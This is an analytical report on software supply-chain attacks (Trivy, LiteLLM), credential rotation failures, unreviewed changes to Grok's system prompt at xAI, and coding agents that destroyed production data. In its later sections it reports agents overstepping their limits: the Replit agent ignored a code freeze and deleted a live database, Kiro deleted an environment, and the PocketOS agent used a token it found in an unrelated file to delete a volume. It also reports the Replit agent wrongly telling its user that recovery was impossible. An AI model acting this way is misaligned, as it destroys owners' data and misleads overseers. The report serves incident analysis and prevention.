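Trivy checks software for known weaknesses. Many companies run it automatically inside their publishing pipelines, where it can often read whatever credentials the pipeline holds. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the automated jobs of Trivy's GitHub project and stole a privileged access token. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials.

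Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) concedes that this rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers kept some access through credentials that were still valid. A company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) says that Aqua's staff did not revoke all the credentials at once and took a few days to replace them. During those days, an attacker with one working token could have used it to read the new credentials as staff issued them.

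Aqua wrote "could have", so this is a possible mechanism, not an established fact. If staff overlooked an old token, they needed a better list of credentials, but if the attackers read the replacements, even a perfect list would not have helped, because the fault lay in the order of the work.

On 19 March the attackers used the access they had kept. Many pipelines refer to a version of Trivy's components by a label, and whoever controls the project can point a label at different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on one component and all seven on another, then used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish an altered version of the scanner. The altered components collected credentials before running the normal scan, so users got the results they expected and had no reason to look further.

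Aqua's team identified the attack within about three hours and removed the altered versions. But the attackers returned three days later, on 22 March, while the team was bringing in the incident response company Sygnia. They published two more altered versions through Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software, and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua says this confirmed that the attackers had regained access after the first containment. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that customers who had downloaded the affected versions between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March might have had their credentials stolen.

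Aqua was therefore much better at noticing the attackers than at shutting them out. It removed the altered software twice, but removing software does not invalidate a credential that someone has already copied.

Aqua's commercial product seems to have escaped the attack, and the company reports no indication that it was reached. Aqua builds that product outside GitHub, with separate credentials and signing systems, and takes in changes from the open-source scanner only after a delay and a security review. This is the company's own assessment, and it had reason to reassure its customers, but the explanation is credible because none of the stolen credentials belonged to the commercial systems.

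Users of the free scanner had to protect themselves, so they needed to know which of their credentials the altered versions could have read. Aqua issued its first guidance on 20 March. Robert, who has written a critical series about the case, argues that the guidance was not detailed enough to be useful until 1 April, thirteen days after the attack.

### From the scanner to LiteLLM

One of those users was LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many AI models through one interface, so it needs its users' keys for each model provider. Trend Micro concluded that the attackers had not specifically targeted AI infrastructure, but that holding so many keys makes services like LiteLLM valuable to attackers who reach them indirectly.

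LiteLLM ran Trivy, a security scanner, in its publishing pipeline. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the pipeline picked up the altered scanner automatically. A scanner needs to read the code it checks, but it does not need the credentials used to publish the package. Keeping the scanner and the credentials in the same place violated the principle of least privilege, and the attackers got in through the scanner.

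On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published an altered version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They published a second one 13 minutes later. Both collected credentials from the computers that ran them. PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the attack began with Trivy. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), which circulated the Python packaging authority's advisory on a security mailing list, makes the same connection but qualifies it with "apparently". Accounts differ on how the altered packages were published. In one, LiteLLM's own pipeline built and published them. LiteLLM says the attackers bypassed its pipeline and uploaded them directly, probably through a maintainer's PyPI account. SOCRadar suggests that the accounts describe different stages of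 one attack, in which the attackers obtained a credential through the altered scanner and then used it from elsewhere, and it reads the packaging authority's advisory the same way. If so, checks inside LiteLLM's pipeline could not have stopped the upload, just as Cline's approval rule could not have stopped version 2.3.0.

LiteLLM's publishing credential also stayed valid after it was stolen, though LiteLLM had far less warning than Cline or Aqua. The altered releases came four days after Aqua's first guidance, and two of those days were a weekend. LiteLLM also first had to realise that the altered scanner had run in its pipeline.

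Besides the PyPI publishing credential, the attackers had access to a compromised GitHub account. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how they used it to close the public report of the attack, wipe 182 personal code repositories and make 70 private ones public. Cancelling only the PyPI credential would not have prevented this.

LiteLLM's users learned of the attack quickly because a mistake in the malicious code set off runaway processes and crashed machines. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch traced the problems on his own computer to the package and reported it. SOCRadar thinks the malicious releases would otherwise have stayed available for considerably longer.

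LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant and stopped publishing until 30 March, when it released a clean version from a new pipeline with isolated environments. Assured (2026) recommends that companies installing such packages impose a waiting period before anyone can use a newly published version. A one-day delay would have kept out both compromised LiteLLM releases, but it would have done little against the altered Trivy components, because the attackers changed versions that users had trusted for years. Aqua tells users to refer to an exact copy of the code by its digital fingerprint, which nobody can reassign to different code.

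### What the figure of 2,500 organisations measures

In August 2026, several security firms published analyses of the files the attackers had collected. CloudSEK counted about 434,000 files and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, Hudson Rock examined an archive of 433,909 files and linked it to 2,488 business domains. SOCRadar worked from 2,188 records of individual organisations. The file counts are so close that the firms were probably studying much the same material, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than three separate counts would be.

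None of the firms counted victims. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that its material consisted of captured files and logs, not data gathered from the organisations it named. It also warned, in a statement quoted by CPO Magazine, that the figures do not prove that every listed organisation "was successfully compromised". SOCRadar rated 56% of its matches as high confidence, but even those only identify whose system a file came from. A company that replaced its credentials on 20 March could be on the list without anyone having used the old ones. Large totals for a single company can also mislead. One entry with 3,459 secrets is based on six files.

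The figures may also leave out some organisations. Some of the leaked credentials had no company name, email address or domain to identify their owner, and SOCRadar calls its data a sample.

Headlines have generally linked the figure to LiteLLM, which is misleading. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations (95%) had data taken before 24 March, when the altered LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published the altered Trivy. Only 103 organisations first appear on or after 24 March, and some of those may also have lost their data through Trivy.

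Most of these organisations were therefore exposed by software that attackers altered using access they should have lost when Aqua rotated its credentials on 1 March. The LiteLLM releases could still do harm, because a company that had already lost some credentials could lose more on 24 March.

SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy stage to get into a European Commission cloud account. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

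### The key that LiteLLM flagged in May

LiteLLM strengthened its defences after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes to the company's release process: a private repository for releases, signed software images, version labels that nobody could move, and a rule that only an account tied to one particular office laptop could publish. In May, the company's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, announced further security fixes, payments for outside researchers who report flaws, and a new product, the LiteLLM Agent Platform, in *May Townhall Updates*.

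On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the platform. The team flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but LiteLLM later admitted that "key revocation did not occur for the master key", in an analysis quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

The key stayed valid for more than four months. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform, which held a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform only needed to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given it a credential that could do anything in the organisation. The attacker used that credential to obtain the credentials of two more engineers.

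The only remaining obstacle was the rule about the office laptop, which LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed earlier in the week of the attack so that two engineers could deliver bug fixes to customers every day. One engineer could then start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one engineer's credential and approved it with another's.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, but it could only prove which pipeline had produced the software, not who controlled the pipeline. The version stayed on PyPI for nearly two hours. The security firm Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. That figure includes automated downloads, so, like CloudSEK's, it is not a count of victims.

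LiteLLM's security controls were less independent than it claimed on the day of the attack, when it wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The owner's credential was a common cause of failure of the kind described earlier, because it gave the attacker power over the project's protections and a route to the other engineers' credentials. The two-person rule checked for two accounts, so one intruder who controlled both could satisfy it.

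LiteLLM's first explanation of how the attacker got the credentials was also wrong. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the company initially believed they came from log files on an exposed internal system. LiteLLM replaced this explanation on 23 October, two days after the attack, and left the old text online with a note that parts of it were inaccurate. Correcting the text openly is good practice, and the error is a reason to be careful with first-day explanations of any incident.

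### What a complete rotation requires

Aqua's description of its own rotation suggests why replacing credentials one after another can fail even when staff make no mistakes.

Suppose an attacker holds two credentials, A and B, and each gives access to where the organisation stores the other. Staff replace A while B still works, and the attacker uses B to read the new A. Staff then replace B, and the attacker uses the new A to read the new B. Staff have now cancelled both stolen credentials, but the attacker holds both working replacements. The result is the same if staff replace B first. The attacker loses access only if staff revoke both credentials before they issue either replacement.

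If A can read B but B can't read A, replacing A first is safe. In practice, staff in the middle of an incident can seldom be sure which credentials can read which. It is safer to assume that any of them might read any other, and that assumption leads to a procedure with five steps:

1. List every credential within the attacker's reach. Staff begin with the secrets held by the machine or job that the attacker controlled, add whatever those secrets could open, and repeat this until the list stops growing.
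2. Cut the attacker's access before issuing any replacement. This includes closing the original hole, stopping the affected jobs and suspending the compromised accounts.
3. Revoke everything on the list together, so that no old credential is still working when the first new one appears.
4. Reissue the credentials from a clean system, meaning one that the attacker could not have reached. Otherwise the attacker may read the replacements without needing any old credential at all.
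5. Test that each service refuses the old credential. Staff have to try the credential itself, because a dashboard may not list it.

The three organisations failed at different points.

| Step | Cline, February | Aqua Security, 1 March | LiteLLM, from May |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Knew that an npm token was exposed, but mistook which one | Incomplete, by its own account | Flagged the master key |
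| Cut access | Done within 30 minutes of Khan's article | Missed: the attackers kept some access | Missed: the master key still opened the platform |
| Revoke together | Missed for npm | Missed: the work took a few days | Missed: nobody revoked the master key |
| Reissue from a clean system | No sign of a problem | Doubtful: the attackers may have read the replacements | Never reached |
| Test the old credential | Missed: staff trusted a dashboard | Would have exposed a forgotten token, but not a stolen replacement | Missed: a test would have shown that the key still worked |

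The last step takes little effort, and it would have prevented the altered Cline release and probably LiteLLM's second incident. It becomes more important as the list of credentials gets longer, because even careful staff can easily miss one, and an attacker may need only one. To take invented figures, suppose staff have 20 credentials to revoke and a 98% chance of revoking each one correctly. The chance that they get all 20 right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so there is a one-in-three chance that at least one still works. If a test then catches nine out of ten of the mistakes, that chance falls to about 4%.

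Testing whether old credentials still work can't make up for replacing them in the wrong order. If the attackers did read Aqua's new credentials, every old one could have been rejected in testing while the attackers still had access through the new ones.

The main objection to revoking all credentials at once is that programs that depend on them stop working until they receive new ones. In routine rotation, engineers avoid this by letting the old and new credentials both work for a while, so that each program can switch over without interruption. This is sensible when nothing has been stolen, but after a theft, an attacker can read the new credentials during the overlap. Aqua has not said why its rotation took days, but staff who have only practised routine rotation could easily allow the same overlap in an emergency.

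The disruption from revoking a credential before replacing it depends on what the credential is for. A project without its publishing credential for a day can't release a new version that day, but everyone can keep using the old one. LiteLLM stopped all releases for about six days in March. Cline and LiteLLM therefore had little to lose by revoking their publishing credentials first and reissuing them later. Credentials that keep a live service running are harder to revoke because doing so can cause an outage for customers. An organisation may have to accept a short planned outage, or first restrict the service so that it accepts the credential only from known machines.

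Staff who don't trust their list of credentials can revoke more than it contains. Aqua eventually locked down all the automated jobs, service accounts and tokens in its open-source organisation. After October, LiteLLM set out to revoke every token for every internal system and outside supplier. Revoking this broadly is expensive and disruptive, and many of those credentials were probably safe, but nobody has to know exactly what the attacker had seen.

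## xAI, 2025: prompt changes without review and a leaked key left active

In LiteLLM's second incident in October 2026, the attacker used two engineers' credentials to satisfy a rule that a second engineer must approve each release. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changes to the chatbot Grok's instructions went live in February and May 2025 without the approval that the company says they needed. That spring, a key to xAI's private models also kept working for about two months after an outside firm warned the employee who leaked it.

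### Why a prompt is a production change

People use Grok in its own app and on the social network X, where anyone can bring it into a conversation by typing its name. By March 2026, 117 million people a month were using Grok's features, according to AgentUpdate. The model receives its system prompt with every conversation, so an edit takes effect almost at once. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a prompt change can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update.

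A change with that reach deserves the same checks as any other production change, but a prompt can easily go live without them. Faulty code often fails to run or fails an automatic test, but any English sentence is a valid prompt, so the publishing pipeline is unlikely to reject a bad one. To test a prompt, staff have to give it to the model, ask a wide range of questions and judge the answers. xAI says it does this before it releases changes to Grok on X, but the tests only help if nobody can publish a prompt without them.

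### February and May

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should".

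He was partly right, because xAI let users see Grok's prompt, which is how they found the change. But they found it only after it had gone live, and changes made by a newcomer who hasn't absorbed the company's culture especially need a second reviewer.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody again changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Gizmodo reported that Grok began answering innocuous questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about violence against white South Africans. The next day, xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the company's "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

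xAI reversed the change and promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI did not name the person responsible, give a motive or publish the altered wording. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that the company also did not explain how that person had such extensive access to the prompt or why nobody noticed at first. Grok gave users a version of the instruction, but chatbots often invent such answers. xAI could give the time of the change to within minutes, so it presumably has a log, and such logs normally record which account made a change. Outsiders cannot verify the company's claim that the change was unauthorised.

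### A written rule and an enforced one

A company can tell its employees not to change a prompt alone, or it can build its systems so that one person's change doesn't take effect. In February, xAI seems to have had at most a written rule. Babuschkin said the employee had made the change without asking, but he did not describe them as bypassing any safeguard. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted xAI's promise in May to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt" without review, which implies that at least some of them still could.

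"Circumvented" could describe several different failures, each needing a technical fix that reminding staff of the policy would not provide. If the review was only a written rule, the person may have ignored it, and xAI would need to block unreviewed changes. If software enforced the rule, the person may have had administrator rights that overrode it, and xAI would need to remove that exemption. Even with software enforcement, the person may instead have edited the live prompt directly and left the reviewed copy untouched, in which case xAI would need to close off direct access to the live prompt.

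A company can test whether its review rule is enforced by asking an employee to try changing one harmless word in a live prompt without approval. If the change goes live, the system does not enforce the rule. The test is similar to trying an old credential after a rotation to see whether it still works.

Requiring a second engineer to approve every prompt change would delay urgent fixes, such as when a chatbot is insulting people. A company can avoid this delay by letting one person restore an earlier, approved prompt and requiring two people only for new wording. That rule would have allowed xAI's quick repair in February but blocked the unreviewed change that made it necessary.

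### July: a change that nobody made to the prompt

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI added an instruction to the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, eight weeks after the May incident, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI did not blame the new instruction. In the explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it traced the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code that runs before the model receives a user's post. The update unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions, which told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI says these made Grok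 echo extremist posts when it should have refused. The company switched the bot off on X after 16 hours.

A rule that only covers edits to the prompt would not have applied to this update, because the unwanted text came from elsewhere in the code. xAI has not said whether a second person reviewed the update or whether anyone ran the usual tests on it. Even a careful reviewer might have approved it, because "keep it engaging" does not look wrong at a glance, whereas the instructions from February and May do. xAI's staff identified the harmful lines by experiment, after the damage had occurred. They would have needed to test the complete text that the model receives, including on threads full of hateful posts, to find those lines beforehand.

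| | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Grok received | An order to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump | An order to give a specific response on a political topic | Outdated instructions on tone and engagement |
| How it got there, according to xAI | An employee changed the prompt without asking | Somebody circumvented the review | A code update added the text |
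| How people discovered it | Users read the prompt | Users saw strange replies | Users and staff saw hateful replies |
| Would a reviewer have spotted it? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Perhaps not |

xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which is hard to explain by Grok copying other people's tone. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model, yet on 12 July Musk wrote, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), that he had spent several hours trying to fix such behaviour through the system prompt. He complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

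Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, rejects the company's account. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed after xAI dismissed him, attributes the episode to clumsy instructions meant to counteract a perceived political bias in the model. Kim and xAI both blame instructions but disagree about whether the instructions reached Grok by accident. If Kim is right, the July failure had less to do with a missed check than with what the company wanted Grok to do.

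Kim has an interest in the dispute, and his allegations are untested. But xAI's later edits give his account some support. The Decoder reported that after the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt of Grok 3, the older model. This may only have been a precaution, but the company evidently thought the published wording might be part of the problem. The prompt for the newer Grok 4 still contained a similar permission.

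### Did the remedies hold?

xAI did publish prompts, and this was useful. Hansen could compare the July wording with the version from two months earlier. On 15 July, xAI changed Grok 4's prompt because the model had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison (2025) was able to link to the exact change on GitHub.

However, the published prompts did not always match the ones in use. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed for the July incident, was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended automating this so that the copy changed whenever a new prompt went live. That would help, but the July text came from code, so xAI would have to publish all the instructions the model receives, not just the main prompt file.

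404 Media found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for a range of characters, including a "crazy conspiracist". The public collection may also have omitted these prompts, since xAI describes it as covering the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X. Readers can criticise the prompts xAI posts there, but they can't tell whether Grok is running on them.

There is less evidence about the other two remedies. xAI has not published any test of its new checks against unreviewed edits. No later incident is known to have involved an employee editing the prompt on their own. This is mildly encouraging, but a company does not have to disclose an edit that nobody outside it notices.

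xAI said its staff noticed the hateful replies on the morning of 8 July, but it did not switch Grok off until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. Staff may have spent that time looking for the cause, but xAI could have taken the bot offline while they searched. xAI has not said whether the round-the-clock monitoring team existed by then, or who had the authority to switch Grok off.

In 2026 the dispute moved from unauthorised prompt changes to prompts that xAI had authorised. The British MP Jess Asato sued xAI over sexualised images and video that Grok had made of her. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), her lawyers allege that the system prompt placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and instructed Grok to "assume good intent". GDN Online reports that the prompt also instructed Grok not to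 help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes.

Code review would not have prevented this if xAI's managers wanted that wording. A reviewer normally checks whether a change does what the company intends, and objecting to the intention helps only if somebody is willing to listen. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI embraced sexualised material as part of a push for users and ignored internal warnings. Stricter control over who may edit the prompt would do little about this failure, which differs from the one in May 2025.

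### The key that stayed valid

The leaked key raises the question of who must receive a warning before a company can act on it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 1 May that a member of xAI's technical staff had put a private key in a public GitHub repository. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok and some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

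GitGuardian, which scans public code for exposed credentials, had sent the employee an automatic alert on 2 March. When it contacted xAI's security team on 30 April, 59 days later, the key still worked. The team told GitGuardian to report the leak through xAI's bug bounty programme, which handles flaws reported by outside researchers, and the repository was no longer available a few hours later.

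The employee did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity, so it isn't known whether they read the alert. They may have taken it for spam, not known how to cancel the key, or been embarrassed. A company can't rely on every employee to overcome these obstacles, particularly when the warning concerns their own mistake.

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone whose job is to deal with it and who has the authority to revoke the credential. Someone else should also be able to see if it goes unanswered. As far as is known, the message of 2 March met none of these conditions. Sending a report to an official address does not guarantee prompt action either, since Khan did that at Cline and waited 39 days. But at xAI, the contrast between 59 days and a few hours suggests that most of the delay came from where the warning was sent. The security team may have added to the delay by first redirecting the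 report to another channel.

Taking down the repository did not cancel the key. xAI has not said when it revoked the key or whether its logs record any use by outsiders. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicised the leak, saw no indication that the key gave access to user or government data. He still considered the two-month exposure a sign of weak key management and insufficient internal monitoring.

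A second xAI key became public on 13 July 2025. *Marko Elez DOGE API Key Leak Exposes Access to 52 LLMs* (Apostol, 2025) reported that Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, had uploaded a script containing the key to GitHub. Better training for xAI's staff would not have covered him. But both keys gave access to xAI's own service, so the company could have cancelled either one without waiting for the person who leaked it.

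## Replit, Amazon and PocketOS: coding agents with production access

In July 2025, December 2025 and April 2026, AI coding agents damaged production systems while working for the systems' owners. The agents used access that people had given them or had left where they could find it. No attacker took part, whereas thieves altered the releases of Cline, Trivy and LiteLLM, and someone at xAI bypassed a review.

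A coding agent can do more of a programmer's work if it has a programmer's access, so people often let it use their own credentials.

### Replit: a freeze that was only an instruction

Replit lets people build apps by telling an agent what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted daily about his progress. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. On the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reported, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database.

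Most software companies enforce a code freeze through settings that block changes to the stored code and stop the publishing pipeline from releasing anything. Lemkin imposed his freeze by telling the agent about it. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them. Neither instruction changed what the agent's login could do. An instruction makes a model less likely to produce a forbidden command, but if the model produces one anyway, the database will run it, because the database checks only the login and has no access to the conversation.

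Lemkin had already seen code freezes fail. In a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he described going back to Replit eagerly "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He kept the live database connected. He had some excuse, since Replit ran both the agent and the database, and people choose such a service to avoid managing logins themselves. The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use the tool in production if it ignores orders. They could do so only if the agent couldn't reach production data.

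Replit chose broadly this remedy. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the company's chief executive responded to the deletion, and Geeks Around Globe lists database separation and safer rollback among the fixes. With separate databases, the agent works on a development copy and does not have the login for the live database. If Replit had set up Lemkin's project this way from the start, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

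Keeping the development and live databases separate gives less protection when a new version of the app is released. An app's code has to match the structure of its database, so a release often applies changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent has deleted a table in development, the release may delete it from the live database too. A person therefore has to check the database changes at release, even if the agent works freely before then.

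### Amazon: an agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026), based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted the service for 13 hours.

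Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that engineer. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

Amazon disputed the report the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. It also said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it.

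The two accounts agree that the access was too broad but disagree about whether the agent mattered. Amazon is right that a misconfigured role is dangerous whoever uses it, but an engineer about to delete a whole production environment will usually stop to think, so an excessive permission can go unused for years until somebody gives it to an agent. The "user" in Amazon's explanation was also an Amazon employee, using Amazon's tool in Amazon's cloud. Calling the incident user error therefore leaves the responsibility with Amazon, though it protects the reputation of a product the company sells. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* is harsher, accusing Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to spare its AI tool.

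Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon did not say whether the engineer had approved the deletion or had switched the requests off. An engineer who sees dozens of such requests a day may approve one without reading it.

Accounts of a second incident conflict. Three employees said that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding tool, had been involved in an earlier outage. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Yet the Financial Times had quoted the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". GeekWire also noticed this discrepancy. The two statements could both be true if the incident affected only a system used by Amazon's staff, but Amazon has not described the event.

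After December, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review "for production access". This could mean that a colleague approves each change, or only that a colleague approves the granting of access. Under the second reading, an agent working for an engineer with approved access could still delete an environment on its own. Giving the agent its own role, without permission to delete anything in production, would have been a more certain remedy. Kiro could still have proposed deleting the environment, but AWS would have blocked the command, and an engineer who agreed with the proposal would have had to carry out the deletion personally.

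In March 2026, several outages hit Amazon's retail site within a week, and one stopped customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a trend of incidents. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that someone later deleted the reference to generative AI from the note.

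Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

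The evidence is stronger for a rule that does not single out AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, drawing on reports of internal documents, describes such a rule, which applied for 90 days to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers who changed these systems had to get additional approvals, document each change and pass automated reliability checks. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in the outage of 5 March.

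Basing the rule on the importance of the system was sensible, because a rule for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers declaring that they used AI. Such a rule may also miss cases like the wiki advice, where the AI tool gave false information to a person who then made the change. The obvious drawback is that reviews take up reviewers' time. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, although it disputes that job cuts caused the increase in outages.

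Amazon has also changed its view of how to measure AI use. Employees said that at the time of the Kiro incident, it wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked this closely. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) announced new guidance in October that puts results ahead of the choice of tool. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, the guidance describes adoption rates as a "deeply flawed" measure when they are disconnected from results.

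### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts apps and databases. Unlike Lemkin, PocketOS already had a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) separate from production. An agent working in staging still deleted the production database on Friday 24 April 2026, a date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

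The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It needed a Railway token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

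Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other action on his Railway account, including deletion. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system deleted the production volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. This also deleted the backups that PocketOS kept with Railway, because Railway stored them with the volume.

Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

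PocketOS got all its data back, according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written within days of the deletion. Railway keeps extra copies at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab says the deletion had also made the customer's backups look unavailable on the management page.

Railway already had a safeguard for this kind of mistake. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, the website for managing projects, Railway gave them 48 hours to change their mind before erasing it. The safeguard did not cover deletions through the programming interface, which scripts and agents use to send commands to Railway. Those deletions took effect immediately, even though scripts and agents can do far more in a minute than a person using the dashboard.

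Railway knew of the difference, because it had documented that deletion through the programming interface was permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), another customer describes deleting the wrong volume through the same interface on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's loss. A Railway employee replied that the interface "bypasses this safeguard" and did not offer to recover the data. Railway has not explained why PocketOS's data could be recovered but that customer's could not.

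After Crane's post, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and backups. Railway (2026) gave the PocketOS deletion as the reason in its product notes of 1 May. If Railway had made the change after the April complaint, or when it first built the delay for the dashboard, Crane could have undone the deletion himself in minutes.

PocketOS could also have prevented the loss on its own by keeping every production token off the machine where the agent worked, because a staging environment protects production only if nobody working in it can find production credentials.

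A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane was wrong to write that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that Railway's process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. But Crane needed to limit what the token could do, and these options only limit where it works. Because a live service's domains belong to production, a token for managing them would probably have had to cover production, where it could also have deleted the volume.

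### Why a "confession" is weak evidence

Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The reply listed rules the agent had broken and stated that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presented the reply as a confession. In Lemkin's case, the agent's messages described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and stated that the agent had "panicked".

A language model answers such a question by generating text that fits the conversation so far. It can list the instructions and commands correctly because they are in the conversation, but the conversation has no dependable record of why the model produced one command instead of another. The model generates its explanation only after somebody has accused it, so an apology that admits everything is a likely response whatever the real cause was.

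Such text can be wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that reversed database changes.

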